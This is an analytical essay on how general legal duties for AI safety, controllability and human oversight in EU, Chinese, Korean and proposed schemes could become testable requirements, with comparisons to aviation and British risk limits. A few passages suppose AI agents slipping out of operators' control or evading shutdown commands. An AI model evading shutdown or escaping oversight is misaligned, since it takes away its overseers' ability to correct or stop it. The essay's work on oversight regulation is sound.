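# Translating general AI safety and controllability duties into testable legal requirements

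## What the laws require, and what would make a requirement testable

Many laws and draft laws on artificial intelligence contain a duty to keep AI systems safe, controllable or under human oversight. Human oversight means that people watch a system's operation, or review its results, so that they can correct, override or stop it. Controllability is broader. It is the degree to which a person or another outside agent can observe, direct, interrupt or take over a system. Laws usually express both as general duties, which state a goal but give no method for checking it and no threshold that a result must meet. Legislators, agencies, standards bodies, companies and courts can supply the method and threshold in several ways, many of them older than AI.

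Chinese and EU texts word these duties in fairly similar ways. In 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, wrote an unofficial model law. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), includes the principle that humans can "continuously supervise and control AI". The draft requires a permit for products on its "Negative List", and applicants must have "safe and controllable technical assurance measures". In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that make and carry out decisions with some autonomy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists "safety and controllability" first among the guidelines' principles. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems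 to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen" by people. High-risk systems are those whose use in fields such as hiring or critical infrastructure could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Chinese texts are also ambiguous because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. The model law's translators chose between the two by context. An engineer would test for safety by looking for harm from the system's own behaviour, and for security by looking for ways an attacker could break in. In the translators' reading, the model law's only explicit requirement to test before release concerns security risks tied to network data. It is therefore unclear whether the assessment report in a permit application must address human control at all.

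### Seven things to specify

A testable requirement says what property is checked, on what system, under what conditions, by what method, against what pass mark, by whom, and with what legal result. The pass mark is the value that a test result must reach for the requirement to count as met. The model law's most concrete control duty is in Article 50, which obliges providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to ensure that humans can intervene and take over "at any time" while a Negative List product runs automatically. Set against the seven elements, it looks like this:

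| Element | What the model law provides |
|---|---|
| Property | Humans can intervene and take over; no definition of a completed takeover |
| System | Products and services on the Negative List, during automated operation |
| Conditions | "At any time"; nothing on the operator's training, the warning given or the kind of fault |
| Method | None |
| Pass mark | None |
| Who checks | The provider carries out an assessment; the state AI body reviews the permit file, normally within 45 days |
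| Legal result | Refusal, suspension or loss of the permit; in serious cases a fine of up to 50 million RMB or 4% of the previous year's revenue |

The draft is fairly complete on who decides and what happens afterwards, but it doesn't specify how to decide whether a system complies. The broad principle of continuous control is weaker still, because it is in Article 4 and the draft's general penalty clause covers only Articles 34 to 51. An invented completion of the takeover duty might require a trained operator to regain control within five seconds in at least 198 of 200 simulated faults, spread at random over normal operation. An independent laboratory would run the trials, and failing the test would block the permit. These figures are arbitrary, and somebody would have to defend each one. The example also replaces "at any time" with a success rate, because no finite number of trials can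 establish that something always works.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that carry the greatest risks to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, which leaves providers to define it while the methods are still in dispute.

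### Why legislators leave the content out

Laws are vague partly for political reasons. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), vague drafting helps a bill pass because each legislator can vote for the meaning he or she prefers. It also makes the law harder to interpret and enforce later.

There is also an economic reason, which legal theorists discuss as the choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts ("do not exceed 50 km/h"). A standard's content is set afterwards, when a judge or official applies it ("drive with reasonable care"). Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that standards bodies publish. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for those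 who judge them later. He treated timing separately from detail, since a rule can be crude and a court can reach a very detailed judgment under a vague standard.

Suppose a rule costs F to write and r each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs f to write and s to apply, with F greater than f and s greater than r. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds (F − f) / (s − r). A duty that binds thousands of firms selling recruitment software probably passes that point quickly. A duty that binds a handful of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose systems, may not, and if the technology changes every few months, the regulator pays much of F again with each revision. Kaplow's second point favors a rule even in that case, because people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to comply, and a safety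 duty is meant to change the design before anything goes wrong.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the choice between principles and rules to frontier AI. It contrasts the principle that such systems "should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, building up regulators' expertise, and moving toward rules over time. This advice assumes, among other things, that risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to devise safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The paper accepts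 that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions fail.

The advice is sensible, but it mostly postpones the difficulty. An inspector who must judge whether a system is "safe and secure" still has to decide what result is good enough. That threshold is the inspector's private judgment, and the next company cannot see it unless the regulator publishes its reasons. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) defends some of this uncertainty, arguing that nobody can remove it all in advance and that, within reasonable bounds, it lets companies, engineers and authorities negotiate what an abstract requirement means in practice. That is plausible for data documentation. It is harder to accept for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot reliably correct or stop it, because the parties might learn from an accident what the requirement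 should have meant.

### Three types of regulation

Whoever specifies what a duty requires must also decide which part of a company's work to regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output, and match a type of regulation to each.

Prescriptive regulation, also called technology-based regulation, intervenes at the acting stage by specifying the equipment to use or the steps to follow. An AI law of this type might require companies to install a particular override switch. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage by setting a result and letting the company choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might limit workers' exposure to a chemical without specifying the ventilation. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan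 for handling them and, in most versions, follow the plan.

Their food-safety case shows how the management-based type works. American meat inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which reveals little about microbes. Rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 made each meat and poultry plant list its hazards, identify the points in its process where it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. Inspectors may review the plan and the records and take their own samples. The plant therefore has definite limits to meet, which it set itself. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is looser, since it makes companies plan reductions but not carry them out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, which is encouraging, though this could mean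 only a few projects each.

Coglianese and Lazer also say when each type of regulation is likely to work. Performance-based regulation needs outputs that the government can measure at reasonable cost. Prescriptive regulation suits industries in which companies operate alike and the technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where the government can neither measure the output nor specify the technology. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put most AI in this last group, because models differ too much in construction and use, and change too fast, for a uniform performance test. They make an exception for narrow tools, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can face the same braking test as any other brake. Their objection is weaker for a property that many uses share, and stopping on command might be one. Even that is not certain, because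 stopping is harmless for a chatbot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

A performance-based requirement is not always testable. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that performance-based regulation sometimes expresses the required result as a metric and sometimes only as a principle. A requirement that a system be "safe and controllable" expresses the result only as a principle.

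### Who supplies the missing content

A legislature can write the numbers into law itself. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). But this threshold only determines which models the heavier duties cover and doesn't measure whether a model meets them.

More often the legislature leaves the job to an agency, which can issue binding rules, advisory opinions or guidance. The Chinese model law, for example, would have the state AI body write regulatory rules and organise technical standards. Standards bodies can also do this work, which *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes as breaking a requirement into "tasks, artefacts, and checks that can be executed and audited". For oversight, a technical standard could require an interface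 through which operators inspect the main decision variables, override outputs and record their decisions. The European standards may not be that specific. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the AI Act's accuracy duty, predicts that they will concentrate on procedure and leave the key choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement agencies. The same paper cites a principle of EU product law that a legal requirement should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even when no technical standard exists. The phrase "effectively overseen" seems too vague to meet that principle.

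Companies supply the content under management-based regulation, and also by default wherever nobody else has done so.

Courts act last, after harm has happened. In the United States, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty already binds AI developers. Judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" from precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. They often treat the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence. But following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's lack of a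 working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that, on this reasoning, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk can acquire legal weight without a new statute.

Litigation produces testable requirements slowly and unevenly. A claimant must trace the injury to the developer's conduct, a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle without producing any law. Damages cannot exceed what the company is able to pay, so liability deters the largest accidents least. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also casts doubt on whether judges can apply an open-ended standard such as reasonable care to an AI system's own decisions. It proposes that regulators set minimum performance standards where they can measure performance objectively, as with medical scans. Judges are more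 used to assessing a developer's precautions, which is the task van der Merwe and colleagues have in mind. In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have defined a duty of care in this field, was dropped in early 2025.

### From a legal duty to a list of checks

Someone still has to translate the legal text into concrete tasks. *MARLA* (2026) warns that if each company does this alone, the assessments will be difficult to compare across companies, sectors and EU member states. The most detailed attempt at a shared translation for the AI Act is *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden.

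They first sort the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, such as human oversight, robustness and record-keeping. They split these into 48 sub-requirements, some explicit in the Act and others reasonably inferred from it. They then attach one or more verification activities to each sub-requirement. The 66 activities come from international technical standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and, where those are insufficient, the research literature. Each activity is labelled by its target (data, model, processes or final product) and as either a control or a test. A control is a process-based assurance, for instance that a procedure, document or safeguard exists. A test is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves under specified conditions.

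The mapping links Article 14, on human oversight, to the sub-requirement "human in the loop" and then to the activity "manual override", which confirms that a human operator can take control of the system at any time during operation. Other activities under the article check that operators can supervise the system, that users can switch AI functions off, and that tamper-evident logs record what the system did. All seven activities under Article 14 are classed as controls. Across the mapping, 53 activities are controls and 13 are tests. Robustness accounts for five of the tests, including stress testing and red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). Classing manual override as a control is debatable, since one could measure whether an operator gains control, and how fast. If it is treated as a control, the check can end once a reviewer has seen that an override exists.

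Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on an AI system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for manual override records that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and reclassify its labels "during development", although the activity concerns operation. The robustness entries are closer to measurement, because the developers ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with synthetic intrusions. For validation, the entry calls for a detection rate, the delay under high traffic and the robustness under noise, but sets no threshold for any of them. The mapping thus supplies the property, the system and the outline of a method, but deliberately leaves the pass mark open, because its purpose is to give assessors a common vocabulary without prescribing how they verify.

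A fatal crash that Coglianese and Crum recount shows how much the gap between having a control and testing it can matter. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not consistently identify what she was. The human driver, who was there to supervise the car and take over if it failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. A reviewer checking for manual override and supervisory control might well have found both present. Only trials with drivers could have shown how often a driver in that seat, after a long uneventful stretch, looks up and brakes within five seconds.

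## Grading AI systems by risk so that the duty varies with the grade

A legislator who cannot yet define "safe and controllable" for every AI system can still decide which systems must meet the strictest duties. Most AI laws and drafts do this by grading systems according to risk. The trigger that places a system in a grade may be its use, its capability, the amount of computation used to train it, or its inclusion on an authority's list. The grade determines which duties apply and, in some schemes, what proof the company must supply and who must check it. The schemes differ most in their triggers, and the choice of trigger matters a good deal to whoever later writes the tests.

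### Intended use as the trigger

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sorts the AI Act's rules into four tiers. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, whose providers must disclose that users are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into the remaining tier, minimal risk. Because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, its oversight requirement would apply to a simple tool that ranks job applicants but might not apply to a coding agent with broad access to a company's servers.

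A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Or it can have a use on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. After a postponement in 2026, the duties apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to products from August 2028.

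On the product route, the provider's description of an AI system does not alone determine whether it is a safety component. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, AI counts as a safety component if the provider intends it to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance qualifies even if the provider sells it purely as an energy saver, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

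Whether a system falls under a listed use depends much more on what the provider says, because the test is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply that test. They are not binding, but the compliance software firm Secure Privacy expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to start from them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

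Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use. A provider cannot lower a system's grade by having a person approve each output, since human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for systems already graded high-risk. This seems right, because a nominal supervisor may do very little, as the Arizona crash showed. A provider who could lower the grade this way would also escape the only rule under which anyone might check the supervisor's work.

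Human involvement can matter in one narrower way. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if the system does only one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
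- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

A provider can cite the work people do around the system as evidence that the system's own task is this limited. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate traits such as performance or reliability. The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies, documents that judgment and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the judgment and fine a provider who misclassified a system to escape the rules.

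A small difference in what a system does can determine whether it is exempt or high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is exempt. If the system works out the necessary qualifications itself from a rough description of the job, it is high-risk.

### Capability and training compute

The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities fall into the top class, which the Act calls "systemic risk". A model that passes the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to this class. Its provider must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also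 designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Providers in this class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Following the EU Code of Practice is one way for them to show that they comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases duties on both a system's area of use and the computation used to train it. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an OhmyNews commentary on Chinese and American AI policy, the Act centres on ten "high-impact" areas of use, including hiring, lending, health care and nuclear power. Providers in these areas have duties that include human supervision. Separate safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the Act's enforcement decree and ten times the European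 one. The science ministry has so far received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and it aims to revise its guidelines by January 2027.

### Official lists and designations in China

China has no comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft has appeared. The most developed schemes come from scholars.

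The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences model law has two grades, requiring a permit for products on its Negative List and only a filing for the rest. The permit requirement covers research and development as well as release, so a company would need permission before it started building. A company must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk. For a product off the list, the provider files a description and its own safety assessment within ten working days after launch. The authority then has 30 working days to put complete materials on file, but it does not have to judge the quality of the assessment.

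No negative list exists yet, and the model law gives the state AI body only broad criteria for drawing one up. In DigiChina's translation of version 1.0, these are the importance of the AI to economic and social development and the harm that could follow "if attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". That wording suits a power grid better than an autonomous agent, because it does not clearly cover a system that slips out of its operators' control without an attacker. Yet the model law attaches its strictest takeover duty to this list. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) still uses a negative list to decide who needs a licence.

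*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a rival draft by legal scholars, proposes a class called "critical AI". It covers AI in critical information infrastructure; AI with a significant effect on rights such as life, freedom and dignity; and foundation models (large general-purpose models) that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use. Other laws could add more types. Unlike in the EU, the authorities would identify critical AI and notify the provider, who would then have seven working days to register.

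The consequences are mostly organisational. All developers and providers must carry out a risk assessment before release. For critical AI they must repeat it at least once a year, set up a dedicated security management unit, name a responsible person and keep an emergency plan. They must also give users an interface that makes "effective manual supervision" easier. The authorities also conduct regular assessments, random inspections and emergency drills. But the draft's list of what an assessment must cover is the same for every grade. It includes bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, ethics review, and whether protective measures are adequate, but does not mention whether people can stop or correct the system.

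In September 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with appendices on grading principles and on managing the risks of AI agents. OhmyNews reports that it has five risk levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow. The 2025 edition based its levels on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and the scale of its use. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

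The appendix on agents also grades individual actions. It calls for human approval of an agent's high-risk operations. This could suit agents better than one grade for the whole product, because the same agent may draft a harmless email and then delete a database. It only works if someone can reliably recognise a high-risk operation before the agent carries it out.

### Tiers that change the proof

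The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a proposal in February 2025 in which the grade determines the kind of proof a developer must give. It scores a system on three properties and counts how many are strong:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight.
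- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence and is in tier 1. The institute put OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, in tier 2 because it was both general and intelligent.

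Tier 0 systems have no requirements. In tier 1, national authorities audit the system before deployment, including by attacking it with and without access to its internals. In tier 2, the developer must register before training. Before deployment, national authorities must approve the developer's assessment, which must bound the risk of major harm below an authorised level. In tier 3, where all three properties are strong, authorities must approve a safety plan before training. Before deployment, the developer must supply a formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. The specification must include controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Tier 4 covers any system trained with more than 10^27 operations or running at more than 10^20 operations per second, and the proposal prohibits these systems until countries agree to lift the cap.

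The institute does not expect developers to prove such things about today's neural networks. It suggests that AI systems could write verifiable code that carries out what the networks have learned. The main uncertainty in tier 3 is whether this would work for a general, autonomous system; if it does not, the tier amounts to a ban.

| Scheme | Trigger | What changes with the grade | What remains undefined |
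|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use | Oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and other duties; registration | What counts as "effectively overseen" |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | What an adequate evaluation contains; how much remaining risk is acceptable |
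| Model law, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Place on the Negative List | Permit instead of filing; human takeover "at any time" | The list; what a completed takeover is |
| Zhang and colleagues' draft | Official designation as critical AI | Yearly assessment, inspections, drills, supervision interface | The "certain level" for foundation models; any test of control |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Risk level, five in all | Voluntary measures in proportion to risk | Binding duties; pass marks |
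| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ten areas of use; 10^26 operations for models | Human supervision and other duties by use; life-cycle risk management for models | How much supervision is enough |
| Future of Life Institute proposal | Number of strong properties; compute cap | Audit, then a bound on risk, then formal proof | The authorised risk level; where "strong" begins |

### One recruitment agent under each scheme

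Suppose a company builds a recruitment agent on a large general-purpose model made by someone else. The agent searches databases for candidates, reads and ranks applications, and books interviews. A human recruiter approves every invitation.

In the EU the agent is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a ranking tool is high-risk even though its users can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The booking function would be exempt on its own, as would a tool that only checks a professional licence against an official register. But the Commission treats linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, and it applies the same rule to agents that coordinate a series of actions. Only separable parts can keep an exemption. The ranking also profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption anyway.

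The company that sells the agent would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The model's developer has its own duties if the model passes the compute threshold, but these concern systemic risk, and meeting them would probably show little about whether the agent treats applicants properly.

In the Commission's examples, a system that ranks vacancies for a job seeker and shows the ranking only to that person is not high-risk, because the job seeker controls it and it operates outside the employer's selection process. Technically, it may be almost identical to a high-risk system that an employer uses to select candidates.

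Under the Chinese model law, if recruitment tools are on the list, the company needs a permit before development and must ensure that people can take over at any time. If they are not, it files a form after launch but must still audit the product at least every two years. Zhang and colleagues' draft is less clear. Hiring affects a person's livelihood, but the draft refers to life, freedom and dignity, and an official could read those words as covering hiring or not. Even if the underlying model is critical AI because of its size, the draft does not specify whether a product built on it inherits the grade. In practice, the company would have to look to the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which say users should keep the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

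In South Korea the agent is high-impact, because hiring is one of the ten areas.

Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, the agent's grade depends on whether one assesses the underlying model or the finished product. The model is general and probably matches experts at many tasks, and the agent carries out many steps by itself. If one grades the agent by its model, all three properties are strong, and the company needs a mathematical proof of controllability for a hiring tool. If one grades the finished product, which does only recruitment, generality is weak and the agent falls into tier 2. The recruiter's approval step might also matter. Autonomy is defined by what the system can do without significant oversight, so the step should not lower the tier if the agent could run without it, but a vendor could argue that the step is built in. The EU avoids this argument by ignoring human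 involvement when it decides whether a use is on the list.

### Describing a product out of its grade

Any scheme that grades systems by intended use gives the provider a reason to describe that use in a way that avoids a higher grade. A company could sell a general assistant, demonstrate it by having it sort CVs, and add a line to its terms of service that forbids use in hiring.

The Commission's draft tries to close this gap by including high-risk uses in a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it forbids. The Commission also notes that a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer who turns a general assistant into a hiring tool may therefore have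 to comply in the provider's place.

This is a reasonable answer to the disclaimer problem, but it creates another problem. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft as effectively presuming that broadly marketed general-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that this may set a high bar. Many providers advertise the same product for human resources, legal research and public administration. If every such product is high-risk, the grade no longer separates dangerous systems from ordinary ones, and nobody could write one test of human oversight that covers all those uses. A provider can avoid the high-risk grade by clearly and consistently excluding particular uses. Doing so loses sales, and that loss is perhaps the best protection against providers who would otherwise exclude every use on paper.

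Even who bears the duty can be disputed. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, sixteen leading arbitral institutions told the Commission in July 2026 that its draft risked regulating the wrong actors. When a tribunal uses AI, it is unclear whether the tribunal or the institution that administers the case should answer for it.

Official designation, as in Zhang and colleagues' draft, stops providers from choosing their own grade, but the authorities then have to find and assess the systems themselves. That is feasible for a few dozen foundation models but looks much harder for thousands of small applications, particularly when companies change them every few weeks.

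### Compute thresholds and time

A compute threshold is harder to evade through wording, but it goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10^25 operations when the EU set its threshold would need about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, which would put it below the threshold with the same capability. Capability can also come from sources that a count of training operations measures poorly, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers or giving it tools.

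Cheaper hardware also lets more companies cross the same threshold, including some whose models are unremarkable. A fixed threshold can thus miss capable models while catching weak ones. The three schemes set their thresholds at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, and these tenfold steps don't correspond to any measured jump in danger.

Compute is defensible as a first filter if there is a way to correct mistakes, because regulators have few alternatives when they need one. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, while capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to report, and hiding a very large training run is harder than making a model do badly on a capability test. The AI Act allows corrections in both directions, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.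 The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

The correction needs some other evidence of capability, however, so the problem of measurement returns as soon as anyone contests a case.

### What the grade supplies to a test

A system's risk grade determines which duties a company has, but seldom what would satisfy them. Of the seven elements of a testable requirement, grading usually specifies the system, often specifies who checks, and attaches a legal result. It leaves open the method and the pass mark, and sometimes the property. The recruitment company now knows that its agent must be "effectively overseen", but not whether a recruiter who catches half of the agent's wrongful rejections would meet that requirement.

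Defenders of grading can answer that it was never meant to do this. Detailed testing is expensive, and it makes sense to focus it where harm is most likely. The European Commission argues similarly that the closed list avoids unnecessary burdens for most systems in the eight areas. Grading by use also makes the later test easier to write. Once the law specifies recruitment, a tester knows who the operators are, what they see and what a serious error looks like. The tester can plant wrongful rejections in a realistic set of applications and count how many the recruiters find. A grade based on compute provides no such setting because it covers a model with no particular use.

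This advantage of grading by use is weakest for loss of control. A capable agent might evade a shutdown command in a warehouse, a bank or a recruitment office, so a scheme that grades by use will cover the problem in some settings and miss it in others. Capability is a better basis for grading that risk, even though it leaves the test conditions almost entirely unspecified.

Among these schemes, the Future of Life Institute's proposal comes closest to a testable requirement, because it specifies a type of evidence for each tier. It still falls short, most clearly in tier 2, where a company must show that the risk of major harm is below a level set by national authorities. The proposal does not say how they should choose that level.

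## Stating the duty as a probability or as the performance of a competent human

The Future of Life Institute's proposal leaves national authorities to choose an acceptable probability of major harm. Aviation regulators faced a similar choice in the 1960s, and engineers still use the figures those regulators chose. For automated driving, regulators have mostly asked instead whether a competent human driver could have avoided the crash. Either method can set a pass mark, which a risk grade lacks.

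### One in a billion flight hours

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. By itself, "extremely improbable" is about as vague as "effectively overseen". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, attaches numbers to it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), whose terms match those of the European regulator EASA, sorts failures by their effect and gives each class a permitted probability:

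| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins or heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
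| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

The last figure came from rough arithmetic by the British regulator during the certification of Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them resulted from faults in aircraft systems. It therefore wanted a new design to have fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so it assumed that there were at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the 10^-7 total, which is 10^-9 per flight hour. The tenth and the 100 were estimates, but the accident rate was a judgment about how often aircraft actually crashed.

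Nobody can fly an aircraft for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The FAA gives a worked example with seven such combinations on a 2.5-hour flight. In one, a component that fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 of failing during the flight. This is catastrophic only if a second component has already failed unnoticed. The second component fails at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and may go 1,000 hours between checks, so the probability that it has already failed is about 4 × 10^-3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10^-9 for this combination. The seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is just inside the limit.

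The example design still does not comply. The rule also limits dependence on hidden failures, and under the FAA's guidance such a hidden failure should have a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The second component's probability is four times that, and checking it every 250 hours would bring it within the limit. Two other combinations of failures break a further criterion, because after the hidden failure they share, the remaining failures are too likely. So a design can meet the overall probability limit and still leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods.

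The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose two channels each fail on one flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in ten billion. If they also share a design error that disables both on one flight in ten million, they fail together about a thousand times as often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes, such as a fire, a lost power supply or a maintenance mistake. The same problem would arise for a company that used one copy of an AI model to monitor another, since both copies might misjudge the same situation.

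The FAA also limits how far manufacturers can rely on calculated failure rates. The rates are imprecise, so a result within a factor of three of 10^-9 can still count as compliant. But a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The figures apply only to causes that are "statistically controllable", and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may use "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when the possible failure is more severe. Much aircraft software falls under this approach. Software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI, so proposals for an aviation-style number for AI should take into account how heavily aviation relies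 on process for software.

### British limits on tolerable risk

British law on workplace safety requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test favours taking precautions but sets no limit on the risk itself. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, published guidelines on tolerable risk after the 1986 report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that it do so.

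The framework in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable and usually need no further action. In between, a risk is tolerable if the company has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. For the risk of death, HSE puts the boundaries at these annual figures:

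- 1 in 1,000 for a worker, above which the risk is normally unacceptable;
- 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk;
- 1 in a million for either, below which the risk is broadly acceptable.

HSE proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for a single accident that kills 50 people or more at any one major industrial site. It derived this from the risk around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, so this limit is also based on a political decision about a known hazard.

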